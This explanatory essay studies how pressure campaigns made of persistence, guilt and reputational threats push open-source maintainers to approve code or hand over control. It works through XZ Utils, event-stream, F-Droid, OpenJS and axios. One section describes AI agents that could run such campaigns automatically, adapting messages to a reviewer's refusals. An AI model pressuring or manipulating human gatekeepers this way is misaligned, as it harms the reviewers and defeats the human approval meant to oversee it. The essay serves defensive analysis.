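# Automated Social Pressure on Human Reviewers as a Way Around Technical Safeguards

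## What does it mean to pressure a reviewer instead of breaking a safeguard?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Companies and governments depend on it, and much of it comes from small projects that one or two people maintain, often without pay. Strangers can propose changes to these projects, and a person decides whether to accept each one. That person is a gatekeeper, or reviewer, which means someone who must approve a change, an access right or an action before it takes effect. An engineer who grants colleagues access to a database is also a gatekeeper. An overseer is a gatekeeper who decides whether to approve an AI system's actions, how to interpret its alerts and whether to keep it running.

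An attacker who wants bad code in a project can attack the technical safeguards, meaning the access rights, signed releases and login checks that software or hardware enforces. Or the attacker can pressure the reviewer by repeating the request, making them feel guilty or threatening their reputation until they approve the code. If that works, no safeguard has failed in the technical sense, because the reviewer was authorized to approve it.

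### How a change reaches users

On GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, a contributor usually copies the project, edits the copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the edits into the original. The project's maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and publish releases, then read the code and comment on it. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, lists four possible outcomes: nobody answers, somebody asks for changes, the maintainers reject the proposal, or they accept it, which is called merging. Before merged changes reach users, a maintainer has to bundle them into a release and publish it, often through a package registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Other developers' tools download the release from there, frequently without anyone looking at what changed.

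The rights along this path are very unequal. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out five levels of access, from "read" to "admin". Everyone has read access to a public project, which is enough to open an issue, send a pull request, comment, and even submit a review. People need write access to give an approval that counts where the project requires one, to merge, to create a release or to publish a package. Only admins can decide who else gets access. They can also require approvals before a merge, as GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains, and on a protected branch (a line of code with extra rules) only they can merge without approval.

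So strangers can comment almost without limit, but they have no authority to make decisions. They need someone with more access either to merge a particular change or to give them a maintainer's authority, after which they no longer need to ask. When an outsider gains that authority, by consent or by deceit, it is called a maintainer takeover. The best-known case is the compression project XZ Utils.

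### What the safeguards check

Access controls determine whether an account may do something, and signatures help establish where a piece of code came from. When a developer signs a change with a cryptographic key and the signature checks out, GitHub labels the change "Verified". GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes the benefit as confidence about the change's origin. PyPI offers something similar for whole packages, called an attestation. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a valid signature amounts to "a proof of access to that identity" while the package was being built. PyPI leaves users to decide whether to trust the holder of the identity.

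A maintainer of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, took this point further in Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026). Trusted publishing is npm's way of tying a release to a verified identity and build process. The essay argues that it confirms who published a release but not whether that person meant to. The essay is mostly concerned with attackers who control a maintainer's computer, a problem that has technical remedies, such as flagging a release from an unfamiliar device. Pressure is harder to detect, because a maintainer who gives in after a month of messages means to publish and does so from the usual laptop, which leaves no anomaly to flag.

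SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard for protecting software on its way from author to user. Version 1.2, from November 2025, extended it to the writing and reviewing of source code. It lists three threats that make code review ineffective: two trusted people collude, someone tricks a reviewer into approving bad code, or a reviewer approves without looking. SLSA says it does not currently address any of them. The list omits a reviewer who looks, has doubts, and approves under pressure. This gap is understandable, since a project can use software to require a second approval but not to make the approvers hard to bully.

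### Pressure and its three forms

For some decades, philosophers have worked on the related problem of what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most answers into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. On the pressure account, a manipulator makes things worse for the target if they don't do what the manipulator wants. Rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail fall in between.

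One of the encyclopedia's examples, from a 1986 book on medical consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, closely fits the reviewer's position. A physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it anyway, because agreeing seems better for the relationship. The pressure makes refusing harder without changing the patient's view of the drug.

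Social pressure means making it unpleasant or damaging for the reviewer to refuse, rather than giving reasons why approval is right. A pressure campaign is a series of messages or public acts that uses this pressure to influence one decision. The messages may come from one apparent person or several. Suppose a contributor has proposed a change to a small library for reading image files, and the maintainer has doubts and hasn't merged it. Pressure on that maintainer can take three forms.

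*Persistence* means asking again after a question has been answered, or asking far more often than the matter needs. A maintainer might receive the message, "Seventh time I'm raising this. What exactly is stopping you from clicking merge?" Each message takes a little of the maintainer's time and irritates them, and a refusal stops the messages for only a few days, while approval stops them for good.

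*Guilt* uses the maintainer's own sense of duty as pressure, as in "People trusted you with this library and you've left them stranded. If you don't have the energy any more, at least let somebody who cares take over." A maintainer who ignores this faces no consequence except feeling bad. Unfortunately, it works best on conscientious people, who are the people one would want in the job.

A *reputational threat* is a threat to criticize the maintainer publicly, such as "If this is still open on Friday, I'm publishing a post about how you treat contributors, with your name in the headline." The maintainer could lose the good opinion of employers, colleagues and other projects.

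In each case the message is about the downsides of refusing, and a reviewer who weighs those against the risk of approving can approve something that looked doubtful on its merits. These tactics also don't require secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips are rather hard not to notice. Noticing the pressure may help a reviewer resist it, but they still have to deal with each repeated message.

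In April 2024, Ginn and Arasaratnam, the heads of two open-source foundations, warned maintainers about attempted takeovers in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. The warning signs they listed included "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" by little-known people, false urgency, and endorsements from other unknown accounts that may be sockpuppets, meaning false identities run by someone who also acts under another name. They advised maintainers to pay attention to how an exchange makes them feel, since messages that produce self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack. They also thought such attacks were difficult to detect with software. SLSA has a rule that no one person should control several accounts, but it applies only to accounts with the power to approve code, so it doesn't cover sockpuppets used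 only to complain.

### What pressure is not

An honest argument can be blunt, urgent and unwelcome without being pressure. "This fix stops a crash on damaged files, and here is a test that shows it" gives the maintainer something to check. A rough test is to imagine that the same message came from someone who will never write again and whom nobody else can hear. An argument would be just as strong, but a threat to publish on Friday would have no force. Reminders are harder to classify, because some repetition is a normal part of working with busy people. Open Source Guides consider a polite public reminder fair after more than a week without a response, and tell contributors not to argue or get hostile once the maintainers have turned a proposal down. That is a sensible place to draw the line, because the maintainer learns from the first reminder that the request is still waiting, but learns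 nothing new by the seventh.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative at all if what they prefer to do is seriously wrong. A maintainer who holds up a fix for a dangerous flaw for months perhaps ought to feel bad, and a message that points this out can be both an argument and a guilt trip.

A reviewer who is deceived about what a change does approves it believing the code is harmless, while a pressured reviewer may approve it despite correctly suspecting a problem. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) treats trickery and non-coercive pressure as seemingly distinct, each accounting for only some of the clear cases of manipulation. A campaign can use both. Sockpuppets deceive the maintainer about how many people are asking, and the apparent crowd adds pressure. Urgency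 can also cut a review short, so that a disguised flaw gets less scrutiny. Deception and pressure still call for different defences, because better tools for inspecting code help against a hidden flaw but do little for a reviewer who has already spotted the problem and is tired of defending the decision.

A high volume of requests can weaken review even when nobody means harm or makes refusal unpleasant. SLSA gives the example of a busy organisation where a team tries to merge 60 changes an hour into the same code. The code stays the same for only about a minute at a time, so a reviewer has about a minute to review the next change before it is out of date. As requests pile up, reviewers also tend to scrutinise them less, which is called approval fatigue. Persistence differs in that the messages all target one decision, which the reviewer has usually already considered.

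In an account takeover, a thief gains control of a maintainer's account without the maintainer deciding anything. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* describes the usual routes. The thief gets hold of a password, or registers the expired internet domain behind the maintainer's old e-mail address and uses it to reset the password. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports a surge of such takeovers, which thieves used to spread malicious software. Account takeovers and maintainer takeovers sound alike but have different remedies. A hardware security key makes it very hard to phish a login, but it doesn't protect against a maintainer who logs in properly and hands over the project.

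Login theft also deserves much of the attention. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda sorted by cause every open-source compromise he could find from those two years. According to Simon Willison's note on the survey, five of the 18 incidents began with phishing, the use of a fake message or page to capture a login. Pressure is one of several routes into a project, and these figures don't show that it is the most common.

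### A user with a real grievance

The maintainer of the image library might receive one more message: "Five months. We can't ship our product because of this bug, a working fix has been sitting here the whole time, and you can't even be bothered to reply. Why do you run this project at all?"

A reviewer cannot tell from a message's wording whether the sender is a developer with a deadline and a fair complaint about a slow maintainer or one of four sockpuppets pressuring the maintainer to accept a later offer to take over the project. Open Source Guides print lines such as "Why can't you fix my problem? Isn't this your project?" as examples of how newcomers should not write, because ordinary, sincere people do write like this.

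Attackers are also hard to identify by tone because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand people who write to projects about delays is an attacker, that every attacker writes bitterly, and that one in twenty honest users does too. Out of 100,000 writers, 100 attackers and about 5,000 honest users send a bitter message. About 2% of the bitter messages then come from attackers, so a maintainer who treats all of them as attacks is wrong about 98% of the time, and most of the people wrongly suspected have a real problem.

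Better evidence comes from the message's context, including whether the account has a history, whether several new accounts are making the same complaint in the same week, and above all what the sender is asking for. A developer blocked by a bug will usually accept a workaround or patch a private copy of the library, but neither helps someone who wants a maintainer's authority. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because a patient attacker can build up a history first.

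The honest user's message is still pressure, because the definition depends on how much harder a message makes refusing, not on the sender's motives. That seems right from the maintainer's side, since a tired person can merge a bad change to placate a sincere user as easily as to placate a fraud.

### When an AI agent does the asking

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or e-mail. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* similarly describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, is stricter and counts only systems that carry out most of their tasks independently, though they may still rely on a person for critical decisions. In practice, a system must also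 have write access to a computer and be able to choose its own tools.

A pressure campaign is automated when an agent writes and sends the messages and chooses its next step based on the reviewer's reply, without a person approving each message. Someone who drafts angry comments with a chatbot and then posts them is still running the campaign by hand. A script that posts "any update?" every Monday is automatic, but it can only repeat the question, whatever the reviewer replies. An agent can read a refusal, look up what the maintainer has said elsewhere, and write a reply that fits both.

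An agent needs no special access to pressure a reviewer. With an ordinary account, it can open pull requests and comment like any other stranger. GitHub's "Verified" label does not distinguish people from machines, because changes signed by bots can also receive it. Using an agent also makes it harder to tell who, if anyone, means harm, since the person behind it may have asked it only to get a change merged, without mentioning pressure.

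## How did an outsider gain control of XZ Utils?

The pressure on Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland who maintained the free file-compression tools XZ Utils, dates from 2022. AI agents could not have run such a campaign then, so people presumably wrote every message by hand. Collin and a few helpers had designed the project's file format between 2005 and 2008. It shrinks files to about 70% of the size that gzip, an older tool, achieves, and it spread to nearly every Linux system. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code without asking anyone, and in February 2024 published a release with a backdoor in it.

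Most of the evidence for how this happened is in the project's public mailing list archive. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists the messages and code changes in chronological order. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reproduces the complaints in full.

### A helpful stranger

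Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small file of settings for text editors. A second followed a month later, and Collin first merged one of Jia Tan's changes on 7 February 2022. Cox considers these early patches harmless even in retrospect, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early academic analysis of the attack, reports no known malicious content in the first contributions. Jia Tan also worked on other projects, and Securelist puts the total at over 500 patches from early 2022 onwards.

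On 19 April 2022 Jia Tan sent the list a patch for a new convenience feature. Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's changes, but he didn't get to this one straight away. About a week later somebody called Jigar Kumar started complaining about the wait.

### Seven messages in eight weeks

Kumar wrote to the list six times that spring and summer, and a second person, Dennis Ens, wrote twice. Ens's first message, on 19 May, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ, because an earlier question had gone unanswered for a week. That was an ordinary reminder, but the other seven messages put pressure on Collin.

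| Date (2022) | Sender | Words used | Main form of pressure | Asks for a new maintainer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Kumar | "years until the community actually gets" the feature | Guilt | No |
| 28 April | Kumar | "Patches spend years on this mailing list" | Persistence | No |
| 27 May | Kumar | "Over 1 month and no closer to being merged" | Persistence | No |
| 7 June | Kumar | "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore" | Reputational | Yes |
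| 14 June | Kumar | "Right now you choke your repo" | Guilt | Yes |
| 21 June | Ens | "the community desires more" | Guilt | Yes |
| 22 June | Kumar | "Why can't you commit this yourself?" (to Jia Tan) | Persistence | Indirectly |

The dates follow the time stamps that Securelist reproduces. Cox puts Kumar's first complaint a few days earlier, on 22 April.

Some of the labels are debatable. The first message is mild, and Kumar addressed it to Jia Tan, though Collin was also reading. The message of 14 June counts as persistence as well as guilt, because Kumar asked again for a new maintainer less than a week after Collin responded. None of the seven messages contains a threat to publish anything. The message of 7 June comes closest to a reputational threat, since everyone on a public list could read its claim that Collin no longer cared about his project.

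Collin answered Ens's question the same day. He apologised for being slow and admitted that he had too little time for the project, so "something has to change in the long term". He added that Jia Tan had been helping him outside the mailing list and "might have a bigger role in the future".

Collin pushed back after Kumar's message of 7 June. He wrote that he hadn't lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He reminded the list that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. He also wrote that Jia Tan would perhaps have a bigger role, but "we'll see".

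Thirteen days later, Ens used Collin's explanation for being slow as a reason for him to give up part of the project. The message was polite, but probably the cruellest of the seven. Ens began with sympathy for Collin's mental health, told him to be aware of his own limits, and then suggested that he give away either the main version or the Java version, because he was maintaining neither well.

In his last reply in the exchange, on 29 June, Collin wrote that finding a co-maintainer, or passing the projects on completely, had been "in my mind a long time". *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) quotes this line, which many retellings leave out. Collin said finding someone wasn't easy because the person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in this software. He called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" and wrote that a change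 in maintainership was in progress. Securelist lists no further complaints to him from Kumar or Ens.

### Rights, one at a time

The Intercept (2024) described the exact timeline of Jia Tan's rise as unclear, and Jia Tan doesn't seem to have been promoted all at once. In September 2022 Jia Tan was posting the plan for the next release. In October Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub. Membership gives no special access by itself but is required for it. On 30 November Collin changed the bug report address so that both of them received the messages, and named both as maintainers in the project's introductory file. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first clear sign of write access.

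Collin did keep checking Jia Tan's work, though. Cox writes that Jia Tan first built a release in March 2023. But according to notes on the period that Collin later published on the website of Tukaani, the project that XZ Utils belongs to, Collin created and signed the files for that release himself, and Jia Tan signed only the label that marks the version in the code. Jia Tan took over the files from the next release in that series. Two versions later, Collin spotted odd file permissions in a release Jia Tan had prepared and asked about them. He compared the contents with a copy he had built himself and let the release go out because he found nothing else wrong.

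*Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a software engineering study of the attack, describes the project's move from its mailing list to issues, pull requests and reviews on GitHub. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the XZ Utils home page to GitHub too, and so gained control of it. Collin says in a statement about the attack that only he ever had access to the main Tukaani website and the original copy of the code. Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, but that was enough to publish a release.

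### The backdoor and a second push

The backdoor let an attacker send hidden commands to the remote-login program on some Linux servers and run anything there without logging in. It was in the release files for XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and affected distributions (packaged versions of Linux) that had connected the login program to a system component that used XZ.

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. The distribution Debian added it to its development branch two days later, and Jia Tan began e-mailing a developer at another distribution, Fedora, to get it included there too. Users of Fedora and related systems then started to see error messages caused by the backdoor. On 9 March, Jia Tan published 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor that no longer caused the errors.

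This time, people at Debian had to approve the new version. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen asked them to adopt it, and the next day two more unknown accounts said they were seeing the bug and would welcome the update. A Debian contributor objected to making such a large change without the package's regular maintainer, and asked that maintainer whether he was still active and well. One of the new accounts answered that Debian should skip the "policy debate" and fix the problem, since the maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years. Debian updated on 27 March. It's hard to know whether the lobbying made a difference, because Debian had taken the first backdoored version within two days of its release, before these accounts appeared, and the second version did fix a bug that real users had noticed.

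Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, stopped the attack. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) recounts that he was running a benchmark when he noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, and published his findings the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version. Nobody had asked Freund to approve anything, so there had been no reason to pressure him. Collin seems to have trusted Jia Tan almost to the end. On 20 March he had sent the Linux kernel developers a change that listed Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code.

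### Were the complainers working with Jia Tan?

Most retellings treat Kumar and Ens as sockpuppets of whoever was behind Jia Tan, but this is an inference. Nobody has identified the operator, and Mastronardi argues that nobody may ever do so.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, but taken together it carries some weight. Cox cites an observation by Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, that many of the e-mail addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. An address that someone has used for years usually leaves a trace. Securelist adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens all used free e-mail services, with addresses made from a name and some digits, and that all three made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Kumar also kept asking for what Jia Tan needed. The first complaints were about Jia Tan's patch, and the last one asked why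 Jia Tan couldn't simply merge it.

Each of these clues is weak on its own. Many people have digits in their email address or use a separate one for mailing lists. The complaints total a few hundred words, which is very little text for comparing writing styles, and "suprise" is a common misspelling. A genuine user who wanted the feature would also have wanted a maintainer with time to merge it.

Ens fits the theory less well than Kumar. In that first message, Ens asked whether to add the missing features to a private copy, as a genuine user might. Ens also wrote to the list again in March 2024 with polite questions about the speed of the Java version, and Collin answered them in detail. An operator might ask such questions to keep a false identity believable, but someone who used XZ for Java would ask them too.

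Securelist admits to being on "shaky ground" here and leaves three possibilities open. A small team may have run all the identities, or one person may have. The third possibility is that Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024, in which case Kumar and Ens may have complained by coincidence. Jia Tan's working hours lend this last idea a little support, since the malicious changes were made at different times of day from the earlier ones. A second person may have been using the account, or Jia Tan may just have been in a hurry.

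Hans Jansen's history makes a late recruitment less likely. In June 2023 Jansen supplied a performance improvement that the backdoor later relied on, then disappeared for nine months until the request to Debian. If the improvement was preparation, the operation was under way at least eight months before the backdoor went in. This doesn't tie Kumar or Ens to Jia Tan a year earlier. The unknown accounts at Debian are better evidence of that link, because they suggest that the operation invented supporters when it wanted a gatekeeper to act. Kumar looks like an earlier use of the same method and was probably a sockpuppet. Ens may well have been one too, but the evidence is thinner.

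### Did the pressure cause the handover?

Most accounts say the pressure worked. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) states that other accounts pressured Collin into adding Jia Tan as a maintainer. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) places "sustained social pressure" at the start of the stage in which Jia Tan gained control. Cox writes "It worked" after saying that the complainers were probably fakes created to push Collin.

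The order of events makes this less certain. When Collin wrote on 19 May that Jia Tan might get a bigger role, he had received two of the seven messages, both three weeks old and about slow patches. Nobody asked for a new maintainer on the list until Kumar did nineteen days later, so that demand can't have given Collin the idea. If the complainers were sockpuppets, Collin's message may have partly prompted the demand by showing their operator that he was open to sharing the project.

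Collin's remark that he had been thinking about a co-maintainer for a long time supports the same conclusion. He made it after weeks of criticism, and people sometimes describe a concession as something they were already planning, so it deserves some caution. But it agrees with what he had written before the worst of the messages arrived.

Collin also had good reasons to pick Jia Tan. After the attack, he reviewed Jia Tan's commits from December 2022 onwards and marked most of them as fine in the Tukaani notes. He praised some, including a large change to the decompression code that Jia Tan had written at his request. He also checked the five releases Jia Tan built before the backdoored ones and found nothing malicious. The review covers work after the handover, but the earlier patches seem to have been sound too. *Wolves in the Repository* argues that Jia Tan's involvement in so many parts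 of the project looks odd in hindsight but is hard to distinguish from the behaviour of an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

Mensching's account is mainly about a maintainer who burns out while other people on the list make demands without offering to do any work, and only the attacker helps. Mensching isn't sure whether Kumar was an accomplice, but the account doesn't depend on it. An overstretched maintainer who wanted a colleague and had one capable volunteer might well have promoted that volunteer even if nobody had complained.

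Pressure could still have affected the timing. Collin's wording was no firmer on 8 June than on 19 May. By 29 June, three messages later, Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer and the change was already in progress. But Jia Tan was also doing more of the work in those weeks, and the first sign of write access came six months after the last complaint. If Collin had mainly wanted the messages to stop, he would probably have acted sooner, although announcing the change may have been enough to stop them.

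Collin's own account in the Tukaani notes is the clearest evidence that persistence could move him. In January 2023, Jia Tan wanted some of the project's tests to use internal parts of the code, and Collin writes that "eventually I gave in". In March, Jia Tan proposed additions to the programming interface, the part of XZ that other programs call. Collin thought them useless, and still does, but Jia Tan "kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in". Both changes were harmless, and Collin didn't always yield. That January, he reversed another of Jia Tan's changes within days because he didn't like it. Giving way on a matter of taste is also a much smaller concession than handing over a project, so it would be a stretch to explain Jia Tan's promotion the same way.

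The archive shows that people with no visible record in the project pressed a tired volunteer to give up control, that at least one of them used his illness to do it, and that he later shared control with someone who abused it. My best guess from the dates is that the complaints sped up a decision Collin was already leaning towards. The public messages can't confirm that, because he and Jia Tan did much of their work together off the list. Collin has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, and his statement says he won't reply to reporters for now but might reconsider once the article is out. As of August 2026, he was still writing it.

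## Did pressure matter in other takeover attempts?

It's hard to tell from XZ Utils alone what pressure does to a maintainer. Collin was tired, wanted a colleague and already had a capable volunteer when the complaints arrived, so any of these could explain the handover. Other projects had only some of these conditions.

### A friendly offer

Around 2011 Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small JavaScript library for handling data as it arrives. By 2018 he had more than 400 packages on npm and had twice replaced event-stream with designs he preferred. In Changelog's interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, he says he was basically ignoring event-stream as its maintainer. Other people's software still relied on it. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* cites over 1.5 million downloads a week and more than 1,600 dependent packages.

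Early that September, a stranger known on GitHub as right9ctrl e-mailed Tarr, saying the package had been useful and offering to spend a few hours a week maintaining it. Nobody had offered before. Tarr's reaction was "Hell yes!", and he gave the stranger publishing rights. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr wrote that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me", and that developers had commonly shared publishing rights since npm's early days.

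The new maintainer then added hidden code aimed at users of one Bitcoin wallet. According to CNCF, the code was available for almost two months, until an outdated function the attacker had used set off a warning in another program. Tarr believes the theft failed completely. He couldn't remove the code because a few weeks after the handover he had given up his access to about 340 old packages, citing his mental health. He had included event-stream because somebody else seemed to be looking after it.

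The attacker put no pressure on Tarr, but honest users had been doing so for years without meaning to. Tarr told Changelog that people would come to him earnestly with problems in packages he no longer cared about, and that letting them down bothered him more than the roughly 20 minutes each request would have taken. He gave this as a reason for the mass giveaway, not for accepting right9ctrl's offer. But he also said he wished the requests about event-stream would go away, which he could expect if someone else took over the package.

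### Months of urging at F-Droid

By contrast, at the open-source Android app store F-Droid, a new contributor proposed a change to the app's search, which users had often complained about. Over several months, the contributor kept asking whether the maintainers would merge it now, and other accounts joined in. Risky Biz News' *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* dates the attempt to June 2020.

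404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* quotes the thread at length. One supporter argued that the change only had to be better than the existing search, and that newcomers who never got anything merged would stop contributing. Both are real arguments, but the second also makes a maintainer feel guilty about refusing. The contributor complained about spending too long debating alternatives and left, promising not to return until the project welcomed good-faith contributions.

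Hans-Christoph Steiner, one of F-Droid's developers, had refused to hurry. He said the search had been bad since the beginning, "so we have time to get this right", and that a mistake could break the app for tens of thousands of people. When he later audited the code, he found a flaw that would have let someone use a search to send commands to the app's database. Risky Biz News reports that he thought the project had been lucky to spot it in time. Luck may have helped him find the flaw, but the maintainers had already held the change back for months over its quality, without knowing it was dangerous.

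It isn't clear that anyone was attacking F-Droid. Steiner wondered at the time whether the flaw was deliberate or he was "just paranoid". After the XZ backdoor came to light, he leaned towards deliberate, because the contributor had deleted the account when the maintainers tried to review the code, and because of the attention from "random new accounts". But this kind of flaw is a common beginner's mistake, and real users wanted the feature. In the F-Droid forum thread *Sort by title first in F-Droid client*, someone who had just learned of the proposal hoped it wouldn't be neglected for being imperfect. Later, *overhaul the search based on two recent merge requests* turned it into a new search mode.

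Reading the code more closely might not settle the question. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), participants noted that a reviewer can only infer intent from what a change does, and that an honest bug can do the same damage as sabotage. Carelessness seems at least as likely as malice here. Either way, the pressure on the maintainers was real, so F-Droid is still a useful example of people resisting it.

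### Six months of e-mails to a foundation

The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, more plausibly resisted an attack. According to Ginn and Arasaratnam's April 2024 alert, its Cross Project Council received a series of similar e-mails under different names, with overlapping e-mail addresses linked to GitHub. The senders begged the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but didn't name any. They also wanted to become the project's maintainers, though they had done little for it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this lasted about six months and took place before the XZ backdoor became public.

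The foundation gave none of them access. The alert mentions the project's security policies and says that maintainers have to earn trust rather than be given it as a "quick fix". It probably also helped that the e-mails went to a council, so no single member had to answer for the refusal. The senders may have been clumsy, too. Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype told Cybersecurity Dive that the attempt didn't seem as clean.

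OpenJS noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The alert doesn't include the outcomes of those approaches.

Four of the alert's eight warning signs concern people: persistent pursuit, false urgency, endorsements from unknown accounts, and a request for maintainer status from a new or unknown person. The other four concern the code: files that people can't read as text, deliberately obscure programming, security problems that start small and grow, and departures from the project's usual way of building and releasing software.

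Two of these signs use XZ as their example, so the list's good fit with that attack is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. The event-stream takeover is a harder test. The offer to Tarr clearly matched only one of the four signs about people, the request from an unknown person, and every genuine new volunteer matches that sign too. The alert's advice to be wary of messages that cause self-doubt wouldn't have helped Tarr either, because he was delighted.

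### Fake companies and stolen logins

In 2026, attackers targeted several well-known maintainers individually, mostly with friendly approaches. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from an account published by one of them, Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the JavaScript package axios. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him. He received an invitation to a group chat with the company's branding and apparently fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed an update, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

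On 31 March the attackers published two malicious versions of axios and used Saayman's account to delete users' warnings about them. Another contributor contacted npm, which removed both versions within about three hours of the first release. SecurityWeek reports that investigators blamed a North Korean group, and that the group used similar tactics on several other maintainers.

This was an account takeover, since nobody had asked Saayman to approve a change he doubted. The attackers invented a crowd, as the XZ operation seems to have done, but used it to make the company look real. Pressure may even have hurt the campaign. Another target, the Node.js maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland, recalls that the messages were too urgent and "oddly persistent", which made him suspicious. He also admits that he might have clicked if he hadn't been so busy that day. Being short of time seems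 to have protected him, whereas it had made Tarr eager to accept help.

In *Be alert*, Harvey (2026) warned developers of the Rust programming language about a similar problem on 17 September. Attackers were arranging video calls "for something positive", such as a job or a contract. During the call, they would try to get the developer to install something, for instance a supposedly missing audio component. The warning describes no guilt, nagging or threats.

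Some attackers hardly deal with maintainers at all. The Shai-Hulud worm, self-spreading malware that appeared in 2025, steals developers' login credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then steal more credentials. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a variant that started from one maintainer's compromised GitHub account on 4 August 2026 and had compromised more than 430 packages by the next day.

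Jia Tan spent more than two years getting a backdoor into a single project. An attacker who wants to rob as many developers as possible therefore has little reason to spend months nagging one of them. Pressure makes more sense for someone who wants lasting control of a particular project, or who can't get past its login security.

| Case | Form of pressure | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
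| event-stream, 2018 | None from the attacker | Stranger gained publishing rights and added malware | Tarr wanted to be rid of the package and took the first offer |
| F-Droid, 2020 | Persistence and guilt, perhaps from honest users | Maintainers didn't merge the change | They refused to hurry, and a review found the flaw |
| XZ Utils, 2022–2024 | Persistence, guilt and public criticism | Outsider became a maintainer and published a backdoor | Unclear: a tired maintainer, a useful volunteer and perhaps the complaints |
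| OpenJS project, before April 2024 | Persistence and false urgency | Senders got no access | The foundation wouldn't promote people with little record |
| axios, 2026 | Little or none; mainly deception | Malicious versions available for about three hours | A fake update gave the attackers control of Saayman's computer |
| ChainDrop worm, 2026 | None reported | Over 430 compromised packages | Stolen credentials |

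### What so few cases can support

Two cases show that pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a maintainer takeover. Tarr handed over event-stream after one friendly e-mail, while six months of e-mails at OpenJS didn't lead to a takeover.

It is harder to tell whether pressure *helps*, because that depends on how often maintainers give in with and without it. The known cases are a poor guide, since a successful takeover becomes public only if someone finds the bad code, and there may be very little of it to find. *Wolves in the Repository* counts just eight malicious commits (recorded code changes) in the whole XZ attack. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* asks whether, before XZ, anyone had badgered a maintainer into accepting a corrupt colleague, and answers, "No one knows (yet)." More than a year later, *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reported that nobody had yet tried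 to automate a search for Jia Tan's patterns of behaviour in other projects.

Failed attempts do no damage, so they are easy to miss for a different reason. Steiner publicised the F-Droid thread almost four years later because it reminded him of XZ, and the foundations also stress the resemblance in their alert. People looking for something like XZ were bound to find cases that involved pressure. A maintainer who had politely turned down a friendly attacker in 2020 would have had nothing to report, and might not remember the exchange.

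This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers pressure 100 maintainers and make friendly offers to another 100, and that ten in each group give in. All 20 successes become public, along with 30 of the failed pressure campaigns but only three of the declined offers. The public record would then show pressure working in 10 cases out of 40 (25%) and friendly offers in 10 out of 13 (77%), although both methods worked equally well. If pressured maintainers were too embarrassed to report what had happened, the error could run the other way.

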